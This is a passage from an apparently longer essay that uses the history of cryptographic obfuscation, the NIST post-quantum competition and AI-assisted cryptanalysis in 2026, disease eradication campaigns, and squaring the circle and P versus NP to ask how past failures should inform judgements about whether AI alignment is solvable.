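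Jain and colleagues describe three weaknesses in this work. Most of the constructions had no real proof of security, only their designers' conjecture. Some had a proof, but it relied on a new assumption invented for the purpose. Most also went through repeated cycles of attack and repair, which made people trust them less each time.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* records how researchers felt about indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). When Aayush Jain, then a graduate student, gave a talk in Japan in 2018, a puzzled listener said, "But I thought iO doesn't exist?" Barak remembered people worrying that "maybe this whole enterprise is doomed". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser said that some zealots kept working on it, but fewer as the years went by. Sahai spoke of a graveyard full of ideas that hadn't worked.

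These doubts were reasonable. The strongest form of obfuscation was provably impossible, and attackers kept breaking the candidates for the weaker form.

### What changed

In 2016 Huijia Lin began looking for a way to build iO from less powerful maps. Multilinear maps are used to calculate with polynomials. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, so 3xy has degree 2. Lin showed that maps of degree 30 were enough for iO. Over the next couple of years she, Sahai and others brought this down to degree 3.

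This seemingly steady progress made nothing safer, because the known degree-3 maps were open to the same attacks as the rest. Researchers could build secure maps only up to degree 2, and Lin says they were stuck there "for a very, very long time". Eventually they compromised by leaving some of the numbers visible. A calculation could then have a higher degree overall, as long as its degree in the hidden numbers was no more than 2.

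To get from these maps to iO, they also needed a new kind of pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. Jain, Lin and Sahai supplied it in August 2020. Their first version relied on four assumptions, and by 2022 they needed only three:

- Nobody can efficiently solve a large system of linear equations if a small, random share of the answers are wrong. This problem has roots in the 1950s.
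- There are pseudorandom generators so simple that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Researchers had studied these for about twenty years.
- In certain groups built from elliptic curves, nobody can efficiently tell a specially calculated element from a random one. Cryptographers had used this assumption since 2004.

Jain and colleagues proved that iO exists if these three assumptions hold in a suitably strong form. Cryptographers had already relied on all of them for purposes unrelated to obfuscation, and had spent years attacking them.

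The weaker target was necessary, but it can't explain the success by itself. Barak and colleagues had proposed it in 2001, and all the candidates that attackers broke after 2013 were attempts to reach it. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers succeeded by finding a way to require less of the maps and to replace untested assumptions with well-studied ones. Jain and colleagues write that exploring the limits of earlier attacks guided their design, so the failures helped. The argument from failed proposals works only if new attempts resemble old ones, but the successful attempt differed in the part that had kept failing.

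In 2021, a year after the breakthrough, a contest for practical obfuscation methods received 97 submissions, and attackers broke all of them before it ended. If we start with an 80% probability that a problem is solvable, and assume each proposal has a 5% chance of working if it is, 97 independent failures lower that probability to about 3%. That estimate may be about right for the kind of method in the contest, which relies on clever tricks without a proof. It would have been wrong for obfuscation in general, because a different kind of construction already existed.

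### Still too slow to run

Nobody could use the 2020 construction in practice, and Jain and colleagues listed efficiency among the open problems. A large quantum computer would also break it.

By 2026 the mainstream line of research on obfuscation still hadn't produced anything usable. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, estimates that those methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Diamond iO, a newer design, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions.

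*Obfuscation (Part III)*, published that August, covers an approach called local mixing, which adds junk to a program and repeatedly swaps small parts of it for equivalent ones. Its developers can't prove it secure based on a well-studied problem. They hope to use AI to repeat, in a few years, the history of hash functions (standard tools for fingerprinting data), which designers and attackers improved over decades until the attacks stopped working. Buterin calls it "a wild and risky bet". Both newer approaches gain speed by giving up some of the firm foundations that ended the run of failures.

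### Sixty-nine post-quantum designs

A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a competition for "post-quantum" replacements, meant to resist such a computer, and posted 69 complete submissions in 2017. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of them attackers had broken by November 2023.

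NIST required every design to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys. Bernstein counts a design as broken if somebody has publicly shown that the smallest version of the original submission falls below that level. Some of the broken designs would therefore still be safe from any existing computer, such as EMBLEM, where the estimated attack takes about 2<sup>121</sup> operations. But researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken designs, and several of the attacks took less than a minute. Bernstein counts unclear cases as unbroken, so he warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

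| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Surviving the first round was some evidence of safety. Of all 69 designs, 52% were still unbroken in 2023, compared with 75% of those that had survived round one. But the other quarter were broken later, some after years of further review. In 2022 a researcher broke a design called Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, other researchers broke SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core. NIST had picked SIKE for the fourth round a few weeks earlier.

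NIST's experts did worse than chance at avoiding the weak designs. They kept ten of the twelve that attackers later broke, but only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that random choices would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may be less secure. Attackers may also have focused on the designs NIST kept, in which case some of the rejected designs look safe only because few people have attacked them. The calculation treats the failures as independent, although four of the ten designs were closely related and were broken by the same advance.

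The competition still produced standards that people use. One of the 69 designs, Kyber, became ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on secret keys. NIST needed only a few good designs, and attackers exposed many of the bad ones before anyone had to depend on them.

### Breaks that were mistakes

Some reported breaks were wrong. One public list of attacks on the submissions described the signature scheme pqNTRUSign as vulnerable. Bernstein traced this claim to an attack NIST had announced, and found that NIST later admitted it had no "concrete attack". He still counts pqNTRUSign as unbroken.

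The same list noted that an attack on a design called LAKE was stronger than expected. Bernstein thinks whoever compiled the list misread a comment that the attack would take more work than LAKE's designers had estimated. A different attack did later break LAKE. The list also left out real breaks of two other designs.

A more famous mistake came from outside the competition. On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper describing a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, a problem that underlies many post-quantum designs. The algorithm didn't cover the versions NIST had chosen, but if correct, it would have badly damaged confidence in the whole approach. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in one step. Eight days after posting the paper, Chen wrote in an added note that he couldn't fix the error and that his main claim no longer held.

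A claimed attack is much easier to check when people can run it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that when a full attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code so that anyone can see whether it recovers real keys. A modest speedup of an attack that nobody can carry out is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to make sure that the theorem states the right thing. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run Chen's algorithm, so specialists had to find the mistake by reading the proof.

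### Predicting failure from a bad record

A cryptographer could also use the record to predict which new designs will fail. Bernstein discusses an example from his own blog. Some public-key systems use operations whose result depends on their order, and their designers present this as a security advantage. Bernstein writes that such systems have a "terrible track record" and asks how likely the next one is to really be more secure. He then asks how much he has biased the answer by using that phrase.

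In his 2023 study he chose to count only known failures rather than predict further ones. Predicting that a design will fail can protect users before anyone finds the attack, but it makes them reject a secure design if the prediction is wrong. He proposes testing any rule for predicting failures on past designs, to see whether it identifies the ones that later failed better than a list of known attacks does.

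In his figures, the failure rate depends heavily on how the designs are grouped. Twelve of the 28 designs in round two were based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. By November 2023 nobody had clearly broken any of the twelve, while attackers had broken ten of the other sixteen. The overall failure rate of 36% was therefore too high for the lattice designs and too low for the rest. But the lattice designs' successes are not independent, since one mathematical advance could weaken many of them together.

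Bernstein worried about this. In his blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), he recalls a 2010 paper's estimate that breaking its 256-dimensional lattices would take about 2<sup>150</sup> operations. Later attacks each removed a little of that security, and designers had to move to much larger lattices. Other researchers had found serious attacks on problems involving the most regular kind of lattice, so Kyber's designers chose a somewhat less regular kind. In June 2026 Bernstein asked whether that defence would hold or fail as earlier ones had.

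He wants people to keep an older elliptic-curve layer running alongside lattice designs in case those designs fail, rather than abandon them. This seems a sensible way to use a bad record, because he looked for a reason why the failures might continue and chose a precaution that does little harm if he is wrong.

### What AI found in 2026

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses that human reviewers missed. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. The attack cut the work needed to recover a key in the smallest test version from about 2<sup>64</sup>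 operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process. No system in everyday use depended on it.

*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA cheaper. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Keys of 1024 bits are a legacy size, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against these methods.

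That month Anthropic also shared a result that partly answered Bernstein's question about Kyber. Its new quantum algorithm solves certain problems on structured lattices, the kind behind ML-KEM, in time that grows far more slowly with lattice size than anyone had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that against the actual standards the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves infeasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would not be nearly enough. The advantage appears only as each block of the lattice grows, but the standards fix the block size and add more blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also says the work does not break lattice-based cryptography.

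The review group expects people to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattice systems, which it counts as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The failure is some evidence of security because Anthropic had just succeeded against structured systems. The group asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each, because outsiders can't judge the failures without that information.

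On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but were not an immediate threat to the public. They added that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

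*Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026) noted on 6 December that the companies have not said which algorithms are affected. A week earlier, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. Until someone publishes more, nobody can record the claimed RSA break as either real or mistaken.

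The companies advise everyone to move to standards that came out of a competition in which attackers have broken almost half the submissions. That is reasonable, because how well the chosen designs have stood up to attack matters much more than the failure rate of the discarded ones. But any surviving design has withstood only the people and tools that have been used against it so far. Two years of expert review turned out to be weak evidence of how HAWK would do against a new kind of attacker.

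### What counts as solved

When cryptographers call a problem solved, they usually mean that someone has defined the goal, built a scheme, and proved that breaking it would require solving another problem that experts believe is hard. In most cases, nobody has proved that the other problem is hard. Experts believe it is hard mainly because good researchers have tried to solve it for decades and failed.

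Cryptographers therefore also argue from failed attempts when they trust a scheme because attackers have failed to break it. Their argument has the same weakness as the one for pessimism about alignment, since the problem may only have been too hard for the people who tried.

A well-known assumption of this kind failed in October 2026. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns puzzles where a person must set many switches to satisfy a long list of rules, each involving three switches. According to the hypothesis, the time to solve the hardest of these puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Xu Yue (2026) reports in China Science Daily that OpenAI's model found a faster method, with a proof that a computer checked. Impagliazzo had found the proof completely unreadable, and Ryan Williams of MIT recruited him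 and Paturi to help turn it into something people could follow.

The hypothesis had stood for 27 years. The review group mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that make use of its failure, but the hypothesis isn't one of the three assumptions behind iO. When Jain, Lin and Sahai announced their construction in 2020, the cryptographer Yuval Ishai said their assumptions would stand "barring a really surprising development". The December statement clears only the post-quantum standards, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the undisclosed weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve assumption that iO needs.

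Cryptographers plan for their assumptions to fail. The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any scheme that breaks. Replacement can still come too late for messages that an attacker has already recorded, and it would not help after an alignment failure that nobody could undo.

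## What do disease eradication campaigns show about success after failure?

By 1966, public health officials had tried to eradicate four human diseases, and every campaign had failed or was failing. The fifth campaign, against smallpox, succeeded. Anyone deciding in 1966 whether to support it had to judge a new attempt after a series of failures, much as people now do with alignment proposals.

Controlling a disease means reducing its spread to a low level. Eliminating it means stopping its spread within a country or region, although travellers can bring it back. Eradicating it means stopping its spread worldwide, so that people can stop vaccinating. A campaign can therefore fail to eradicate a disease even if it eliminates it from forty countries.

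### Four campaigns that fell short

*Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history, starts with hookworm, an intestinal parasite. Donald Henderson, who directed the smallpox campaign, co-wrote the chapter.

In 1909 John D. Rockefeller pledged $1 million to clear hookworm from the southern United States in five years. Health workers tested people's stools, gave drugs to anyone with worms and promoted privies to keep the eggs out of the soil. By 1914 they had screened more than two million people and treated 500,000, and the Rockefeller Foundation later extended the work to 52 countries. No one checked carefully whether the method worked until years later, when studies found that about as many people were infected as before, although they had fewer worms and were less ill.

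Yellow fever looked more promising. The mosquitoes that spread it in cities breed around houses, and in 1901 William Gorgas, a US Army doctor, rid Havana of the disease in eight months by destroying their breeding places. The Rockefeller Foundation began a wider campaign in 1918. Its planners believed that no animal carried the virus and that the disease couldn't persist in towns of fewer than 50,000 people, so they worked mainly in cities.

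From April 1927 to March 1928, nobody reported a case of yellow fever in the Americas. Then the disease reappeared in north-east Brazil and reached Rio de Janeiro. Few rural clinics had been sending in reports, so the lack of reported cases had been weak evidence that the disease was gone. Brazil began collecting liver samples from people who died of fevers, and the samples showed that yellow fever was widespread in the countryside. In 1932 researchers established that wild animals carried the virus in the jungle, beyond the reach of mosquito campaigns in the cities.

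Fred Soper, who ran the Brazilian programme, turned to exterminating the mosquitoes themselves. When an African malaria mosquito invaded Brazil, most experts thought trying to remove it was hopeless. Soper's staff of about 4,000 eliminated it in less than two years, and he repeated the success in Egypt. He concluded that administrators' lack of vision was a bigger obstacle than lack of technology.

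Soper's thinking shaped the malaria programme, which WHO's member states approved in 1955. Workers sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months. Spraying had already worked extremely well in some countries. In the parts of Venezuela with accurate records, annual malaria deaths fell from 173 per 100,000 people in the early 1940s to 2 per 100,000 in 1949. Some mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, and the planners took this as a reason to hurry.

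The planners left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where mosquitoes in many areas bred all year. Elsewhere, every country had to follow the same detailed manual, and the planners thought further research unnecessary. Wilbur Downs, who studied malaria in Mexico, warned officials there that the clay in mud walls broke down DDT. Soper put both hands round Downs's neck and shook him, and soon afterwards Downs's superiors told him they were ending his project.

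WHO's malaria eradication programme made progress. In 1959, 26% of people in malarious areas lived where it had cut malaria to less than one case per 1,000 people, and by 1966 that share had risen to 59%. But most of the gains came in countries that were growing richer or had a season without mosquitoes. In 1969 WHO's Director-General reported that global eradication would not be possible for many years, and WHO went back to controlling malaria wherever it couldn't eradicate it quickly. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) puts the programme's cost from 1957 to 1975 at more than $2.5 billion.

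Yaws, a bacterial infection that disfigures skin and bone, seemed easier because one injection of penicillin cures it. Rinaldi (2012) reports in *Yaws Eradication* that the campaign treated some 300 million people in 46 countries between 1952 and 1964 and cut cases by 95%. Henderson, in *Eradication*, says it treated only 50 million, which suggests how poor the records were. He writes that for ten years the campaign had no system for tracking infections. When researchers finally tested blood samples, they found far more people infected without symptoms than expected. Inspectors looking for sores had missed these people, and the disease returned.

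### The vote in 1966

WHO's member states rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic in 1955. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the idea in 1958, and the member states approved it unanimously a year later but provided hardly any money. From 1959 to 1966, WHO spent 27% of its funds on malaria and 0.6% on smallpox.

By the mid-1960s many experts had given up on eradicating any disease. The microbiologist René Dubos predicted in *Man Adapting* (1965) that eradication programmes would end up as "a curiosity item on library shelves". He thought they would probably be a poor use of resources even if eradication were possible, and that many people would rather buy a vaccination certificate than have the vaccine. Marcelino Candau, WHO's Director-General, privately doubted that anyone could eradicate smallpox and thought countries would first have to build their basic health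 services. UNICEF, which had helped pay for the malaria programme, refused to join another mass campaign.

In May 1966 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, voted on a budget that included $2.4 million for smallpox. The budget needed 58 votes and got 60, with 26 against and 12 abstentions. The vote was on WHO's whole budget, which was due to rise by about 16%, though Henderson and Klepac describe it as a vote on the smallpox plan. France and the United States proposed smaller budgets that still set aside at least $1 million for smallpox. The narrow result is therefore better evidence of what governments were willing to pay than of how many of them thought eradication impossible.

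Smallpox was also declining, though staff at WHO's headquarters knew little about it. The number of countries where the disease was endemic, meaning it spread continuously, fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in early 1967. China had stopped transmission by the early 1960s, but it wasn't yet a member of WHO and didn't release the data until 1978. The record the sceptics relied on therefore lacked some of the biggest successes.

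### What made smallpox different

Smallpox spread from person to person, mainly through close contact, and no animal was known to carry it. It caused a rash that almost anyone could recognise. In Indonesia, one worker could find outbreaks across a wide area by visiting schools and showing children a picture of the rash.

A single dose of smallpox vaccine gave protection, and a freeze-dried version developed in the 1950s could survive more than a month at 37°C. But many laboratories made it badly or didn't make it at all. In 1967 perhaps 80% of the vaccine meant for the programme was seriously substandard, but by 1973 all of it met the required standard. A new two-pronged needle needed only a quarter of the usual dose. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate about 500 people a day.

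The early plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate 80% of the population of every affected country within four or five years. From 1967, the campaign added surveillance and containment. Clinics reported every week whether they had seen any cases. A small team went to each outbreak, vaccinated everyone nearby and searched for more cases. The virus dies out if it can't reach anyone unprotected, so a team that arrives early enough can end an outbreak without vaccinating the whole country.

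In India, reports of smallpox cases passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late. The campaign sent 130,000 health workers to search villages, and eventually every house, in ten-day sweeps. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search. Even so, Henderson considers the stable vaccine more important than surveillance and containment. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up containment programmes.

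The organisers had also learned from the malaria programme. They let each country adapt its methods and counted cases from the start. They also kept doing research, although senior WHO officials objected that enough was already known. By 1973 smallpox was endemic in only five countries. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and on 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated. The campaign cost about $300 million, according to Healio's *Pivotal strategies in smallpox eradication* (2013).

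### What a sceptic could have known

After four failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a one in six chance of succeeding. That estimate is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the campaigns, but people in 1966 knew a good deal about why the earlier ones had failed.

| Campaign | Main cause of failure | Did smallpox have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | People stayed infected despite drugs and privies | No, vaccination had ended transmission in many countries |
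| Yellow fever | Wild animals carried the virus | Apparently not |
| Yaws | Many people had no symptoms | Rarely, since most patients had an obvious rash |
| Malaria | Planners relied on one insecticide and rigid rules | Partly, since health services were weak in the same countries |

The evidence for this comparison was available at the time. Zhdanov argued in 1958 that smallpox would be much easier to eradicate than other infectious diseases, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had stopped its spread in 1936. In 1965 WHO's Director-General counted 12 more countries that seemed to have eliminated it since 1959. In several former French colonies in Africa, the freeze-dried vaccine had stopped transmission even though many people hadn't received it. Smallpox later returned to some of those countries from outside, but they had shown that the method could work in poor tropical places.

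A sceptic could fairly have replied that experts had been wrong about causes before. The planners of the yellow fever campaign had wrongly believed that no animal carried the virus. Researchers did not confirm that smallpox had no animal carrier until the campaign against it was under way.

Dubos and Candau were also right to worry about some obstacles common to every disease. Civil war held up the work in Ethiopia, and officials in Somalia hid cases. Governments and other donors gave WHO only $79,500 in cash for smallpox between 1967 and 1973. Henderson writes that the campaign succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". The causes of the earlier failures therefore gave good reason to put the odds of success well above one in six, but they didn't make it certain.

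The count of four failures is debatable. It includes yaws, which the World Health Assembly never committed to eradicating worldwide. It leaves out Soper's successes against the malaria mosquito in Brazil and Egypt, and the United States' elimination of several livestock diseases within its borders. The failures also weren't fully independent, since Soper wrote of the "essential identity" of the malaria and yellow fever programmes.

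Even a one in six chance of success could have justified trying to eradicate smallpox. The United States' share of the special smallpox budget was about $0.8 million for the first year, and it thought it was spending $20 million a year on routine vaccination. A one in six chance of saving that $20 million is worth about $3.3 million a year. The United States also paid for a large programme in West Africa, so its full costs were higher. But failure would have cost it mainly money, while a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could do far more harm.

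A reader can judge alignment proposals the same way, by asking why earlier ones failed and whether a new one has the same weakness. A method that relies on human raters to judge work they can't understand deserves worse odds than the overall record suggests, and one that avoids this problem deserves better. But supporters of smallpox eradication could point to whole countries where their method had already worked, while alignment researchers can point only to successes with present systems.

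### After smallpox

The success in 1980 allows a second comparison between predicting from the number of past successes and failures and predicting from their causes. Laplace's rule now gave the next campaign a two in seven chance of success, higher than before, and many experts were eager to choose another disease. Henderson and the virologist Frank Fenner told a meeting that year that no other disease was suitable because none had smallpox's combination of advantages, and nobody has eradicated another human disease since.

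The one later success was against rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and related animals. An African vaccination campaign in the 1960s and 1970s almost eliminated it, but the virus survived in a few remote areas and spread again in the 1980s. Later campaigns had a vaccine that lasted for weeks without refrigeration, and trained local herders to give it. International agencies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011. As with smallpox, a single vaccination gave lasting protection, and the virus couldn't persist for long in wild animals once it was gone from cattle.

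Polio lacks some of these advantages. Most infected people never become paralysed, so health workers can't find every outbreak by looking for paralysed patients. In the late 1990s Henderson warned that the vaccine spoiled in heat and didn't always work, and that the hardest years were still to come. In 1988 the World Health Assembly had set a goal of eradicating polio worldwide by 2000.

Cases of wild polio, which exclude outbreaks caused by mutated vaccine virus, fell to six worldwide in 2021 but then rose again. There were 52 in 2025, with 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan, the only two countries where the wild virus is still endemic (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). By late October 2026 the year's total had reached 48, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Afghanistan had 42 of those cases, twice its total for all of 2025. Xinhua's *Afghanistan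 registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan health authorities blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

Guinea worm has come even closer to disappearing. People catch it by drinking water that contains its larvae, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. There is no vaccine or drug for it, so health workers teach people to filter their water and to keep out of ponds while a worm is emerging. The Carter Center, a charity founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, leads the campaign. Its *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports ten human cases in 2025, down from 15 in 2024 and about 3.5 million in 1986.

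In the 2013 interview, Henderson rightly picked Guinea worm as the one disease that might be eradicated next, and he called civil disorder a major challenge. He didn't mention animals, which have since become the main obstacle. The worm also infects dogs and cats, and countries reported 683 infected animals in 2025, 445 of them in Cameroon. WHO had certified Cameroon free of the disease in 2007, but the worm later came back from Chad (The Carter Center, 2025).

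The animal figures for 2026 are mixed. Cameroon had 52 infections from January to March, down from 151 in the same months of 2025, according to The Carter Center (2026). But in November, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported that animal infections were rising in one province of Chad after several years of decline. The Carter Center usually announces the year's human cases the following January.

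### What the unfinished campaigns achieved

Neither the polio nor the Guinea worm campaign has reached its goal, but both have prevented much suffering. Pakistan had 31 polio cases in 2025, down from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). The Carter Center estimates that the Guinea worm campaign has prevented more than 100 million cases. Even the hookworm campaign reduced illness and left the southern United States with a network of county health departments.

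Officials could also try again after a failure. WHO launched a second campaign against yaws, which continues even though it missed its 2020 target. But gains can disappear when an unfinished campaign stops. Yaws returned after health services turned to other problems, and treatment teams had to go back to places they had already cleared.

The malaria programme also set back malaria research. Its planners were so sure of DDT that they neglected research into other methods for about a decade, and the number of malaria specialists shrank. When WHO gave up on quick eradication in 1969, it had few alternatives ready and few people who could develop them.

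## How can an impossible problem be told from one that is only unsolved?

WHO gave up on eradicating malaria quickly, but it didn't say that eradication was impossible. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris came closer to declaring problems hopeless. On 3 May 1775, its members voted to stop examining attempts to square the circle, methods for dividing any angle into three equal parts, and designs for perpetual motion machines, which would do work forever without fuel.

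Squaring a circle means drawing a square with exactly the same area as the circle, using only a ruler and compass. The German mathematician Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. The Paris Academy of Sciences had been turning away claimed solutions for more than a century before anyone could show that it was right to do so.

### The vote of 1775

Members of the Academy had seen more than 300 essays on squaring the circle since 1686, according to *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005), a history of the ban. The last one came from de la Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans. He claimed that π was 256/81, or about 3.16, although Archimedes had shown two thousand years earlier that it was less than 3.143. He also believed that the square root of a number was an eighth of it.

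One of the four reasons the Academy published for its decision was mathematical. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had given proofs that no general method could square every slice of a circle, and the members supposed that the same was true of the whole circle. That doesn't follow, because a task can be impossible in general and easy in a special case. For example, no method using only a ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts, but it is easy to divide a right angle that way.

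The Academy's other reasons were practical. Its members had learned over seventy years that criticism didn't change the authors' minds. A rumour that governments had promised a large reward kept new essays coming. The Academy also said that the obsession had ruined families, though Jacob finds that only about ten of some 150 authors behaved unreasonably. One of them, a doctor in Lyon, promised a large sum to anyone who could refute him, and a court made him pay it.

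The 300 essays were weak evidence that squaring the circle was impossible. Most of the authors knew little geometry, so the hit rate would have been close to zero even if a method existed. Many mistook a measurement from a drawing for an exact value. Jean d'Alembert, the mathematician who pressed for the ban, had once written six reports on ten essays by one monk that all contained the same mistake. Because of such repetition, the effective number of attempts was far below 300.

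Better evidence came from the failure of able mathematicians since antiquity, and from Johann Heinrich Lambert's proof in 1768 that π isn't a ratio of whole numbers. The proof refuted de la Frainaye and everyone else who offered an exact fraction. It didn't settle whether the circle could be squared, because some irrational lengths are easy to draw, such as the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1.

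The essays did, however, give the Academy excellent evidence that the next amateur's essay would also be wrong, whether or not the problem was solvable. The vote of 1775 was reasonable as a rule about what to read, but it would have been much less reasonable as a claim that the problem was impossible. The Academy's members seem to have understood the difference. In 1701 its journal had remarked that if geometers were content with strong likelihood instead of proof, they would long ago have declared the problem impossible.

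If the Academy had been wrong about the circle, the mistake would also have done little harm. Mathematicians already knew π to far more decimal places than anyone needed. Some authors believed that an exact value would help sailors find their longitude, which did carry a prize, but the two problems are unrelated. Rejected authors could still publish, and many did. The Academy also didn't refuse everything. In 1777 it examined an essay called "On the impossibility of squaring the circle", which turned out to be about perfectly round, indivisible bodies. Jacob suspects that the title had made members hope for a real proof of impossibility.

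If the Academy had wrongly dismissed a perpetual motion machine worth a fortune, its inventor could have exposed the mistake by running it in a public square. An alignment method for a superintelligence has no comparable test, so if the people who fund and read proposals all refused to look at new ones, they might lose a sound method without ever discovering their mistake.

### From broken machines to a law of physics

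The Academy rejected perpetual motion on the grounds that a force can't produce an effect greater than its cause. In 1847 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz made that idea exact. Centuries of failed machines had made it plausible that nobody can get work out of nothing, and he derived the conservation of energy from that assumption.

The law of conservation of energy has correctly predicted the results of many experiments on heat, electricity and chemistry that had nothing to do with perpetual motion. Those successes are a much better reason to reject a new perpetual motion machine than the failure of earlier ones, and they allow an examiner to reject a design without finding the fault in it. Alignment researchers don't yet have a law like this, supported by evidence other than their own failures. If they did, Yampolskiy's comparison of safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine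 would be convincing.

Squaring the circle stayed unsolved for two thousand years because people "simply hadn't invented the right ideas yet", as Aaronson puts it in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, not because the question itself was at fault. They needed a way to turn drawing into algebra. Each step with a ruler and compass finds a point where lines or circles cross, and the equations for these points contain no power higher than a square. Every length drawn this way, starting from a length of 1, therefore solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Pierre Wantzel used this approach in 1837 to prove that no ruler-and-compass method divides every angle into three equal parts. Lindemann then proved that π solves no such equation, which rules out drawing a square with an area of π, the area of a circle of radius 1.

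The proof that the circle can't be squared rules out every construction with ruler and compass, including those nobody has thought of, but it doesn't rule out other methods. In 1750 d'Alembert's colleague Patrick d'Arcy rejected the solution of an engineer who had rolled a cardboard circle along a straight line. The engineer's measurements were bad, but a perfect circle rolling through one full turn does mark out a line as long as its circumference, and from that line anyone can construct the square. A proof that something can't be done always applies to a particular set of tools, and it may be possible with another tool.

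### Thousands of problems and no fast method

For some problems, the evidence of impossibility is stronger than a run of failures but weaker than a proof. P versus NP is the best-known example. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set for which it can check a proposed answer that quickly. Thousands of problems in NP, from timetabling to circuit design, are "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

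*Reasons to believe*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, promises ten arguments for believing, without a proof, that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. The record of failed attempts is strong evidence even by itself. Programmers, engineers and biologists have all run into these problems and had good commercial reasons to solve them quickly, and a fast method for any one of the problems would have led to fast methods for all of them. This record is much closer to thousands of independent attempts than twenty alignment proposals built on four ideas are. The same people have found fast methods for many other problems, so their failure on these is informative.

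Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP either, but that failure is very weak evidence that P = NP. Mathematicians have hardly ever been able to prove that a natural problem must take a long time, even when nobody doubts that it does, so we would expect them to have failed here even if P ≠ NP.

Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, relies more on the pattern of failures than on their number. As researchers map the problems known to be easy and those known to be NP-complete, the two regions keep almost touching, but no problem has ever crossed from one to the other. He compares the border to "an invisible electric fence". One of his examples is the set cover problem. Suppose you want to hire as few people as possible while covering *n* skills between them. A simple method is to keep hiring whoever adds the most missing skills. The resulting team is never more than about ln *n* times as large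 as the smallest possible team, or about seven times for 1,000 skills. Other researchers have proved that if a fast method could always beat ln *n* by even 1%, P would equal NP.

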